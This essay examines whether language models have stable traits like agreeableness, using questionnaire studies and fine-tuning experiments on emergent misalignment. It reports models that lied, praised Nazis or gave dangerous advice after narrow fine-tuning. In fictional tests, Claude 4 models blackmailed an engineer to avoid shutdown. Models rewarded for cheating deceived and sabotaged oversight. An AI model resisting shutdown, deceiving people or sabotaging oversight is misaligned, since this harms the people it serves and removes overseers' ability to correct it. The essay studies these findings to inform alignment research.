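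In a commentary published with Asendorpf's, Riet van Bork, Mijke Rhemtulla and Denny Borsboom reply that a total can be a cause. The time it takes to find an empty seat on a train depends on how many people are aboard. Once that number is known, the number of women doesn't improve the prediction. The number of women would improve a prediction of how many high heels are on the train, so whether the total or one of its parts matters depends on the outcome. Researchers could check this for agreeableness. If a model's record of flattery predicted its endorsement of wrong sums just as well as a full agreeableness score did, the rest of the score would add nothing to the prediction.

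Barometer readings wouldn't keep predicting storms if nothing connected the two, so even someone who had never heard of air pressure would have good reason to look for a connection. Similarly, if a trait score correctly predicts new behavior, the old and new behavior probably share a cause, or one affects the other. A mere restatement of the old behavior would give no reason to expect such a connection. Correct predictions therefore refute the third premise, and the trait is no longer empty, although it may be a symptom of the cause rather than the cause itself. Predictions about what happens when developers retrain a model can separate these possibilities better than predictions about a model that stays the same.

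### Different units for different purposes

Personality researchers increasingly treat prediction and explanation as separate tasks. Mõttus, Wood and colleagues (2020) argue in *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* that description, prediction and explanation often need different methods and units. They also argue that the Big Five have become the default for all three mainly because these traits are familiar and convenient.

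For prediction, they recommend judging a statistical model by its accuracy on people whose data weren't used to build it. The model doesn't need to be simple or make psychological sense, so it can use hundreds of separate questionnaire items if they help. Adding items together can discard useful information. In one questionnaire, older people were more likely than younger people to say they take charge, but less likely to say they make others do things. Both items count toward assertiveness, so a total score hides the difference. In the same research, individual items carried more than twice as much information about age as the Big Five scores did.

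To explain behavior, Mõttus and colleagues suggest studying specific behavior in specific circumstances. They suspect that differences in broad traits often have no single cause that anyone could identify or change. This is awkward for defenders of broad traits, because narrower measures may predict behavior better and particular mechanisms may explain it better. Agreeableness could remain a convenient summary even if it isn't the best tool for predicting or explaining behavior.

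They also point out that psychologists often say a trait "predicts" an outcome when they have only found a correlation between two things already measured. Most studies of language models use the word in this looser sense, including the two large ones discussed below. A correlation can show that a score would be useful for forecasting, but the forecast still has to succeed on models the researchers haven't examined.

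### A fair test

A trait score can seem to predict new behavior when the questionnaire already covered that behavior. If a model reports on a questionnaire that it tends to agree with users, and the score is then tested on whether it agrees with users, a correct prediction shows only that the model described itself accurately. Anna Baumert, Manfred Schmitt and Gabriela Blum, writing in the same set of commentaries as Asendorpf, therefore call for trait measures whose content doesn't overlap with measures of the behavior the traits are supposed to cause.

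The tester must also predict the direction of the effect in advance. Meehl (1990) complains that many theories in psychology are too weak to predict a particular value, and imply only that one group will score higher than another or that two measures will be correlated. He had argued since the 1960s that hardly anything has exactly zero effect, so a large enough study will nearly always find a difference, and a researcher who guesses its direction at random will be right half the time. One correct prediction of direction is therefore weak support for a trait. A series of them is stronger support, and a correct prediction of the size of an effect is stronger still.

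Finally, a trait score has to make forecasts more accurate than the record of past behavior alone would. A tester can often forecast what a model will do from that record, without using an agreeableness score.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A tester wants to forecast how often assistants abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. The record is the percentage of wrong sums that each assistant has endorsed. The trait score is its agreeableness, from 1 to 5, on a questionnaire with no items about arithmetic or changing one's answers. The tester predicts that more agreeable assistants will abandon more correct answers, and then uses data from a first group of assistants to work out two rules:

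record alone: forecast = 10 + 0.5 × record

record and trait: forecast = −20 + 0.5 × record + 10 × trait score

The trait score has a positive effect in the second rule, as the tester predicted. The tester then applies both rules to four assistants that weren't in the first group.

| Assistant (invented data) | Wrong sums endorsed | Trait score | Forecast from record alone | Forecast from record and trait | Correct answers abandoned |
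|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| B | 20% | 4 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| C | 60% | 3 | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| D | 60% | 4 | 40% | 50% | 47% |

The forecasts from the record alone miss by 8, 7, 4 and 7 percentage points, an average of 6.5. With the trait score added, they miss by 2, 3, 4 and 3 points, an average of 3. Most of the improvement comes from pairs like A and B, which have identical records but different trait scores. If A and B had both abandoned 20 percent of their correct answers, and C and D 40 percent, the forecasts from the record alone would have been exactly right, and adding the trait score would have made three of the four wrong.

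A real test would need many more than four assistants, and even then something other than the trait could explain a better forecast. If the tester recorded only ten sums per assistant, the record would be unreliable, and almost any related measurement would improve the forecast. The high scorers might also all come from one developer, and the developer's name might then predict just as well as the trait. A careful tester would therefore use a long record and add the developer to the first rule before crediting the trait with any improvement.

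### Twelve models and the human pattern

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that report a trait also behave as psychologists would expect of people who report it. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models (models fine-tuned to follow users' requests) a standard Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Six were small open models, and the other six were larger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered three times under each combination of three standing instructions and three randomness settings, for 27 runs per model.

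The models then did tasks that the researchers had adapted mostly from psychology experiments:

- **Risk-taking.** In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.
- **Social bias.** The model pairs words associated with different social groups, such as typically Black and typically white names, with good or bad attributes.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states it again on review. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two statements of confidence.
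- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score depends on whether it switches to the user's side.

This design meets two of the conditions for a fair test. A card game has little in common with a questionnaire item about being talkative, and Han and colleagues took the expected direction of each effect from earlier research on people. Extraverted people tend to take more risks, for example, and people with more self-control tend to rely less on stereotypes. The researchers did not compare the trait scores with a record of past behavior, but the scores predicted behavior too poorly for this to matter much.

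Only about 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent went in the same direction as expected in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Among the Big Five, agreeableness matched the human direction most often, at 62 percent, and neuroticism least often, at 45 percent, but neither figure was clearly different from chance.

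The 24 percent is well above the roughly 5 percent of associations that should have been significant by the usual standard if the self-reports were unrelated to behavior. The self-reports may therefore contain some information about behavior, although repeated runs of the same model can make chance patterns look reliable. Researchers can't use the human pattern to interpret that information. A researcher who had chosen the directions after seeing the results could have presented every significant association as a success.

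The results for individual models need more caution. Han and colleagues related each model's trait scores to its own behavior across repeated runs. Within one model, those scores vary only because of the instructions, the randomness setting and chance. A model with a perfectly steady personality would have almost no variation in its scores, so its traits would appear to predict nothing. This part of the study tests whether a model behaves more agreeably when it describes itself as more agreeable, not whether agreeable models behave differently from disagreeable ones.

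The researchers also tried to change the traits. They told models to adopt an agreeable personality, using three styles of prompt, and checked whether they could identify the runs that had received this instruction from the questionnaire answers or from behavior on the sycophancy task. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the instruction by more than 30. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by about 1.4 for the prompt style with the largest effect, and made almost no difference for the style with the smallest. Telling models to be self-controlled similarly changed what they reported about themselves without reliably changing how they played the card game.

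A model can thus describe itself as very agreeable on request and be hardly more likely to change its answer to a moral dilemma. The result might still be different for the household accounts, because endorsing a wrong sum is a mistake, whereas a model that changes sides on a moral dilemma, which has no agreed answer, may be giving reasonable weight to another opinion.

### A questionnaire written for models

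The Big Five could be to blame for these failures. If human trait words don't fit the ways models differ, a human questionnaire would predict badly even if models had stable traits and described them accurately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

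Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Factor analysis of 240 of the items produced five traits, which don't correspond closely to the Big Five. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Answers to the items for each trait correlated with one another, and the same five traits appeared when Contreras analyzed two halves of the data separately.

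To compare these self-reports with behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could prompt the relevant behavior without requiring it, and collected five responses to each from all 25 models, for a total of 2,500. Three language models judged the responses, except those from their own developers' models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

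| Trait | What a high-scoring model reports | Self-report and human ratings | Model judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and organizes its answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
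| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The self-reports failed this test on four of the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The test should have been easier than the one Han and colleagues set, because the raters judged the same qualities that the models had described.

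Unreliable ratings can make a correlation look too small. If the ratings have a reliability of *r*, even a perfect self-report can correlate with them at only about √*r*. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31, so the maximum correlation was about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 is 71 percent of that. Unreliability doesn't explain the result for guardedness. Its ratings were the most reliable, at 0.62, which gives a maximum of about 0.79, but the self-reports correlated with them at −0.14.

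With only 25 models, the figures for individual traits are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for responsiveness runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so a moderate relationship is possible for that trait. The average over the five traits is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so self-reports are unlikely to be even moderately accurate in general.

For responsiveness, the language model judges' ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for human ratings. The judges' correlation remained after Contreras adjusted for the length and formatting of the responses. The difference between judges and people was only just significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. But most large studies of model behavior now use language models as judges, and a researcher who relied on them here would have concluded that the questionnaire worked for this trait.

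### Results in favor of trait scores

The most favorable results come from a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues. As Contreras describes it, they gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models. For the largest instruction-tuned models, they found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 between the trait scores and established human benchmarks. When they prompted models to take on particular personalities, the text the models then wrote changed as expected.

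The high correlations are evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same trait agree. This agreement makes the answers hard to dismiss as random, but it is not enough to establish predictive surplus, which requires a score to predict behavior that such measures do not cover.

The changes in the models' writing are closer to a test against new behavior, because writing isn't a questionnaire answer. But the prompt that raised the trait score also changed the writing, just as falling air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. The score could therefore predict the writing even if the model has no lasting trait. If prompts about personality affect how a model expresses itself more than what it decides, the result is also consistent with the study by Han and colleagues, which failed to change sycophancy.

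In that study, larger models tended to match the human pattern more often, at 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one of the 12 models would appear to beat chance by luck is about one in four. Still, the trend with model size is a reason to repeat the test on current models.

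Verbosity provides the strongest support for Contreras's questionnaire. People tended to find models wordier when those models reported adding more disclaimers, introductions and offers. However, confirming this correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a response (0.12). Even a confirmed result would mainly show that models can describe this habit accurately. To have predictive surplus, the verbosity score would have to predict something else, such as whether the model asks unnecessary questions before starting a task.

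### Whether the trait or the questionnaire failed

These studies are strong evidence against using questionnaires to measure models' traits, and the near-zero correlations that Zhao and colleagues found between self-reports and work records support the same conclusion. All of these findings are much weaker evidence against the traits themselves, because a questionnaire can fail to measure a trait that a model has.

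The ratings Contreras collected suggest that models differ in ways their self-reports don't reflect. People and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were more guarded, with a correlation of 0.63, but the models' own descriptions didn't help identify them. This agreement is limited evidence for a trait because the people and the judges rated responses to the same 20 requests. It shows that the differences are visible in those responses, but not that they would appear in responses to other requests.

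A model might have a tendency but describe it badly for several reasons. It usually begins each conversation with no record of the others, whereas a person answering a questionnaire can draw on years of memories. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match the description. The format may also matter, because when the questionnaire measured the same tendencies through direct statements and through short scenarios with four possible responses, the two versions ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). Contreras also mentions that the model Mixtral scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a standard questionnaire but 5 out of 5 on a described situation.

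But a defender can't blame the questionnaire for every failed prediction, because then no result could count against the trait, just as none could count against the stamp-collecting drive. The defender has to name a better measure in advance and accept its result.

An alternative is to score the trait from behavior. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this can work for some narrow tendencies. For example, a planning score from office work could help forecast how much a model will plan when it writes software. But the score is little more than a record of past planning, so it can't forecast better than that record, and it fails the last condition of the fair test.

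For the household accounts, a tester could score each assistant's agreeableness from its praise of weak poems, needless apologies and lenient judgments of users' plans, and use the score to forecast how often it will endorse wrong sums. The tester would compare these forecasts with ones based on the developer's name and any existing record of arithmetic conversations. If the agreeableness score made the forecasts more accurate for new assistants, it would have the surplus that McCrae and Costa describe. A user could then choose an assistant for bookkeeping partly by how it reviews poems, even if nobody yet knew why assistants that praise weak poems also tend to endorse wrong sums.

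## Predicting what training on one behavior does to others

Researchers can test a language model's traits by training one behavior and seeing whether others change. Psychologists can seldom do this, and they can't copy a person for comparison. Researchers can copy a model's weights, fine-tune each copy on different examples, and ask both the same questions. For example, they could train one copy to approve wrong sums, then compare how the two review poems. The copies start out identical, so any consistent difference between them comes from the fine-tuning.

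Training a model on one behavior helps settle whether that behavior shares a source with another, which correlations between models could not. If a researcher trains a model only on the sums and its poem reviews change too, something inside the model connects the two behaviors.

### Why a trait predicts spread

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the household assistant on thousands of conversations in which it endorses users' wrong sums. It will presumably endorse more of them afterwards. Whether it will also praise more weak poems depends on where the two behaviors come from. A simple way to write this is

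*bᵢ* = *λᵢs* + *uᵢ*

Here *bᵢ* is how often the model shows behavior *i*, *s* is the strength of a shared tendency such as agreeableness, *λᵢ* is how much the behavior depends on that tendency, and *uᵢ* covers everything specific to the behavior. Fine-tuning on wrong sums (behavior 1) can change *s*, *u*₁ or both. With Δ standing for "change in", the effect on any other behavior *j* is

Δ*bⱼ* = *λⱼ*Δ*s*

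If the model has only separate habits, every *λ* is zero and training one habit should not change the others. If it has the trait, other agreeable behaviors should change in fixed proportions. For example, if praise for poems depends on the trait twice as much as needless apologies do, training that raises praise by 10 percentage points should raise apologies by about 5.

If training on one behavior did not change the others, that would not refute the trait, because the training might have changed only *u*₁. A tall person who practices one basketball shot gets better at that shot without getting taller. Defenders of a trait should therefore state in advance which training they expect to change the trait itself. Otherwise they can claim that any result fits the trait, since they can say the training was the wrong kind whenever other behaviors don't change.

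### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow behavior can change how it behaves in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers then asked about other things, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" is behavior that conflicts with what developers intend, which in these studies is mostly malicious or harmful answers.

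The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how general the change was. Even on the selected questions, most answers were not misaligned, so saying that the model became evil exaggerates the result.

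The effect also occurs without training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance. For each field, they prepared correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same kinds of question. Wrong advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice did not, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject isn't enough to cause the effect.

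Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score highly. When they rewarded wrong answers, misalignment spread again, although the model had no malicious text to copy. But rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks made it deceive and sabotage oversight more often, without making it broadly misaligned.

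These results are hard to explain as a list of separate habits, but they don't establish a single trait of malice. If one shared tendency produced all the harmful answers, copies of a model with the same overall rate of misalignment should also misbehave in the same ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. Some of this variation could come from differences between the original models, since a shared tendency may affect their behaviors to different degrees. Still, a single misalignment score evidently leaves out much of what fine-tuning changed.

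The effect is also sensitive to details that have little to do with character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after training on only a few good examples. Differences in response length explained most of this apparent recovery. Once the researchers removed those differences without changing the meaning, they could move the models in and out of misalignment repeatedly. Anyone who cites a quick recovery as evidence about a model's character should therefore check response lengths first.

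### The same code in a classroom

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other copies on two control datasets. One paired the programming requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the second dataset contained the same insecure code, learning to write it can't fully explain broad misalignment. They suggested that the request matters because it can explain the code without bad intentions.

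A trait hypothesis fits this result well. Opening someone's door at night without permission gives others a reason to expect theft, but a locksmith doing it at the owner's request does not. If fine-tuning changes a model according to what its answers would reveal about a person who gave them, the classroom request should make a large difference.

But the classroom dataset is a weaker control than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it and put the test questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The model then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time on average. Models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same message, so the message alone was not responsible. If the classroom examples had suggested only a helpful teaching assistant, mentioning a class should have been harmless. In GPT-4o the effect was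 only 0.3 percent, so this may not happen in every model.

Nadaf's control worked less well in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Copies trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while copies trained on the classroom version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. The classroom version therefore did not produce the lower rate that is supposed to reveal the role of intention, and if anything its rate was higher.

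Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With poisonous recipes making up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. A list of separate habits would not predict that the harm would spread from cooking to making money, and a general trait would not predict that it would do so only when the question mentioned the sea.

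The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can produce "conditional personas", characters that appear only when a prompt contains certain cues. This describes the fish results well, but the trait then explains somewhat less. If researchers can add a new persona for every cue, they can fit any result, much as an observer of Funder's Mary could add a new trait for every household decision. The idea yields predictions only if researchers specify which cues will matter before testing them.

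### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a general explanation of why training on one behavior changes others. In their account, a model first learns from its training text to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. When developers train on a particular answer, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

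One way to make this precise is to treat each training example as evidence about the character. By a standard rule of probability,

odds after = odds before × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

The two probabilities are the chances that a malicious character and a helpful one would give the answer. Suppose the odds of a malicious character start at 1 to 99, a probability of 1 percent, and that a malicious programmer would slip a security flaw into the code half the time, while a helpful one would do so by accident 1 percent of the time. A single flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of malice to about 34 percent. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters would be equally likely to write it, so the odds would not change.

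Fine-tuning makes many small adjustments to a model's weights, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of this comparison. The comparison still shows how their account avoids circularity, because one can infer the persona from the insecure code and then use it to predict how the model will answer questions about politics.

### What the model predicted and what it accommodated

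Most of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite was already public when they wrote. Researchers had reported emergent misalignment a year earlier. They had also found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds then described the United States as having 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. The persona selection model explains both results, but only after the fact. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that its basic idea had been in circulation since at least 2022, but emergent misalignment surprised researchers, so the idea had evidently not led them to expect it.

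An explanation that accommodates old results can still deserve some credit if it connects several of them with one assumption. A good example is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code during fine-tuning and leaving it out during testing. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The instruction accounts for the bad code just as the classroom request does, so the result is less paradoxical than it sounds. A longer instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a closely matched one that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not work.

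According to Tan and colleagues, the flawed answers are less surprising to the model when the instruction is present, so there is less pressure on the whole network to change. This explanation also covers traits unrelated to morality. When they fine-tuned a model on answers in capitalized Spanish with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

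Another experiment by Tan and colleagues is harder for the persona account to explain. They fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect. Few people would infer malice from someone's taste in recorder music. The instruction about an evil assistant reduced the misalignment here too, and they infer that the model had somehow taken the odd tastes as a sign of malice. That may be right, but they inferred what the tastes suggested from the behavior that followed, and the account is informative only when it uses what the training data suggests to predict the behavior.

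Marks and colleagues make predictions that could fail. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to keep its standing instructions confidential could train it to reply either that it doesn't know what they are or that it can't share them. Both replies protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, so the persona selection model predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. Marks and colleagues cite no experiment that tests this. A researcher could test it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same questions, one with each reply, and comparing how often they lie about unrelated matters.

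They also predict that stories about well-behaved AI systems will improve an assistant's behavior, because the Assistant draws on what the network has learned about AI characters. Earlier support for this includes a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which more descriptions of good AI behavior in the initial training text led to better-behaved assistants. Anthropic published further evidence three months after the essay.

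### When character training carries over

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models with access to a company's email sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by writing thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, the rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

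Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced the rate much more, to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

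The most efficient training data was very different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, with no company email or threat of shutdown. Three million tokens of this data worked as well on the tests as the 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test, and the model trained on it did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent.

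Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters also helped. Together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The persona selection model predicts this result, but the result is not a clean test of its ability to forecast, because Anthropic had used these methods since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before the essay, and both Marks and Olah worked on the study.

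The failure of the first remedy is harder for the trait explanation to account for. If training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it, 10,000 refusals to sabotage or blackmail should have had a large effect. A defender can reply that an ordinary assistant would usually refuse anyway, so each refusal is weak evidence about its character, while a careful explanation is stronger evidence. In the formula above, a bare refusal would have a ratio close to 1. The same reasoning would explain why training on a few thousand insecure answers changed other behavior so easily, since a helpful assistant would hardly ever give such answers.

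This reply is reasonable, but Kutasov and colleagues found the weak effect surprising, so nobody seems to have used this reasoning to predict it. A defender could test the reply by asking people, before any training, how strongly each set of answers suggests a good character, then checking whether training on the highest-rated sets changes other behaviors the most.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect it only in a narrow range of situations. A developer therefore can't assume that a trait produced by training in some situations will appear in all others. Lindsey is one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, and the finding doesn't refute that model, which allows for training that conveys little about character.

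### Objections to persona explanations

Critics can object that the persona selection model can explain a failure in too many ways. Marks and colleagues discuss an exchange in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was true, answered that it was false, and then corrected itself. Few human characters would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent Assistant but did it badly, as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist character state it wrongly.

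This is plausible for simple mistakes, but it needs a limit. If we count behavior that suits the character as support for the theory and treat all other behavior as a faulty portrayal, no behavior can count against the theory. In the household accounts, asking for the total directly would help show whether the network simply adds badly, because if so it should get that answer wrong too.

Preferences may also come from something other than the character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task and a dangerous one, and had the network continue the user's text. In 88 percent of the continuations the coin landed on the side that led to the harmless task, and in 1 percent it landed on the other side. Before its training as an assistant, the network showed no such preference across many versions of the test.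 Here the Assistant's preference affected the user's words. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the network has acquired preferences of its own, and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains.

Some training effects seem to bypass character. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans discusses experiments in which one model passed a preference to another through strings of numbers. A reader could not tell from the numbers what sort of character wrote them, so asking what sort of character would write them does not help predict the effect of such training. The effect was strongest when both models had the same base model, which suggests that the numbers affected the second model through details of its weights.

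### Similar texts and simpler solutions

A rival explanation that doesn't involve traits is that fine-tuning may change a model's answers to a new question to the extent that the network processes that question like the training questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this with the finding that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would receive misaligned answers. This explanation accounts for the unevenness that a single trait does not explain, and it fits the fish recipes and the classroom message.

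Similarity in wording or subject can't fully explain how training generalizes. Advice to users about their dilemmas worked better per token than the practice scenarios, even though it resembled the blackmail tests less. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of values for the assistant, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The models generalized to different values. The fine-tuning examples can't explain this difference, but the earlier documents may have taught some of the values directly.

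Another rival explanation concerns the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a model can learn the first behavior without the second. But the broadly misaligned solution fitted the training data better with a smaller change to the weights, and when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

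A commenter on the post proposes a reason. Training penalizes a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the training answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with the rule "always give bad advice" assigns the bad answer a probability of 0.9. A model with the rule "give bad advice only on medical questions" must first decide whether a question about jaw pain is medical or dental. If it is 95 percent sure that the rule applies, and would otherwise give the bad answer a probability of 0.01, then

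*p* = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.86

The penalty is about 0.16 for the narrow rule and 0.11 for the general one, so the optimizer favors the general rule even though every training example is about medicine.

This explains, without mentioning character, why training takes the general route. But as another commenter objects, it assumes that "give bad advice" is already a simple rule for the network, covering medicine, politics and money. If bad medical advice and praise for dictators had nothing in common inside the model, no small change could produce both. The optimizer account therefore depends on some shared structure, which a defender of traits can say is the trait. A critic can answer that the structure may represent something else, such as wrongness or harm in general.

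Nadaf tried to determine whether such structure exists before fine-tuning. He contrasts an inference account, in which bad examples are evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating, with an accumulation account, in which changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect other behavior too. When he divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects, broad misalignment increased by more than combining separately trained changes could explain. The inference account predicts this, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be bad in general than someone who gives it on one.

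He also found a small set of directions in the original model's activations that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the first set also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the result doesn't show that those directions affect only the spread of misalignment to other behaviors. All of these results come from the one model in which the classroom control failed.

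### Separating agreeableness from error

In the household accounts example, a researcher could separate these explanations by fine-tuning two copies of the assistant on almost identical conversations. In one set, users propose that 48 and 37 make 75, and the assistant wrongly agrees. In the other, users propose the correct total of 85, and the assistant wrongly insists on 75. The sets share the same subject, the same kind of error and most of their wording, but the assistant is agreeable only in the first. The researcher would then ask both copies to review weak poems.

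| Explanation | After training to agree wrongly | After training to disagree wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness connects the behaviors | More praise for weak poems | Less praise for weak poems |
| A general tendency toward error or harm | Worse answers on many subjects | Much the same change |
| Similarity between texts | Changes mainly in conversations about sums | Changes mainly in conversations about sums |
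| Separate habits | More endorsement of wrong sums only | More rejection of correct sums only |

If the two copies' poem reviews change in opposite directions, that would be strong evidence for agreeableness, because the two sets don't differ in error or subject matter. If both copies give bad reviews of good poems, that would suggest a general tendency toward error. The researcher should also train a third copy on conversations in which users practicing for a bookkeeping class ask the assistant to go along with deliberate mistakes. If the persona account is right, this copy should praise weak poems no more than it did before training, even when the user mentions a class.

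## Comparing the trait with explanations from training and prompts

A trait explanation can be unnecessary even if it is not circular. Suppose an assistant's agreeableness covers many kinds of behavior, researchers have found what produces it inside the model, and it predicts how often the assistant will endorse wrong sums. Someone who knows how the developer trained the model, what its activations were and what the user wrote may still not need the trait to explain what the assistant did. Philosophers have had the same argument about whether the fragility of glass helps cause it to break, or only its molecular structure does.

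### The redundancy argument

J. L. Mackie held in 1977 that a disposition is the same thing as its physical basis. On this view "fragile" is another name for a molecular structure, so someone who already knows the structure learns of no further cause by hearing that the glass is fragile. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argued that dispositions and their bases are distinct, and that dispositions therefore cause nothing. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, breaks their argument into steps, which run like this for glass:

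1. Fragility has a causal basis, a certain kind of molecular bonding.
2. The bonding and the fragility are different properties.
3. When something strikes the glass hard enough, the bonding and the blow are enough to break it.
4. If some properties are enough to produce an effect, no other property helps to cause it.
5. Therefore the fragility does not help to break the glass.

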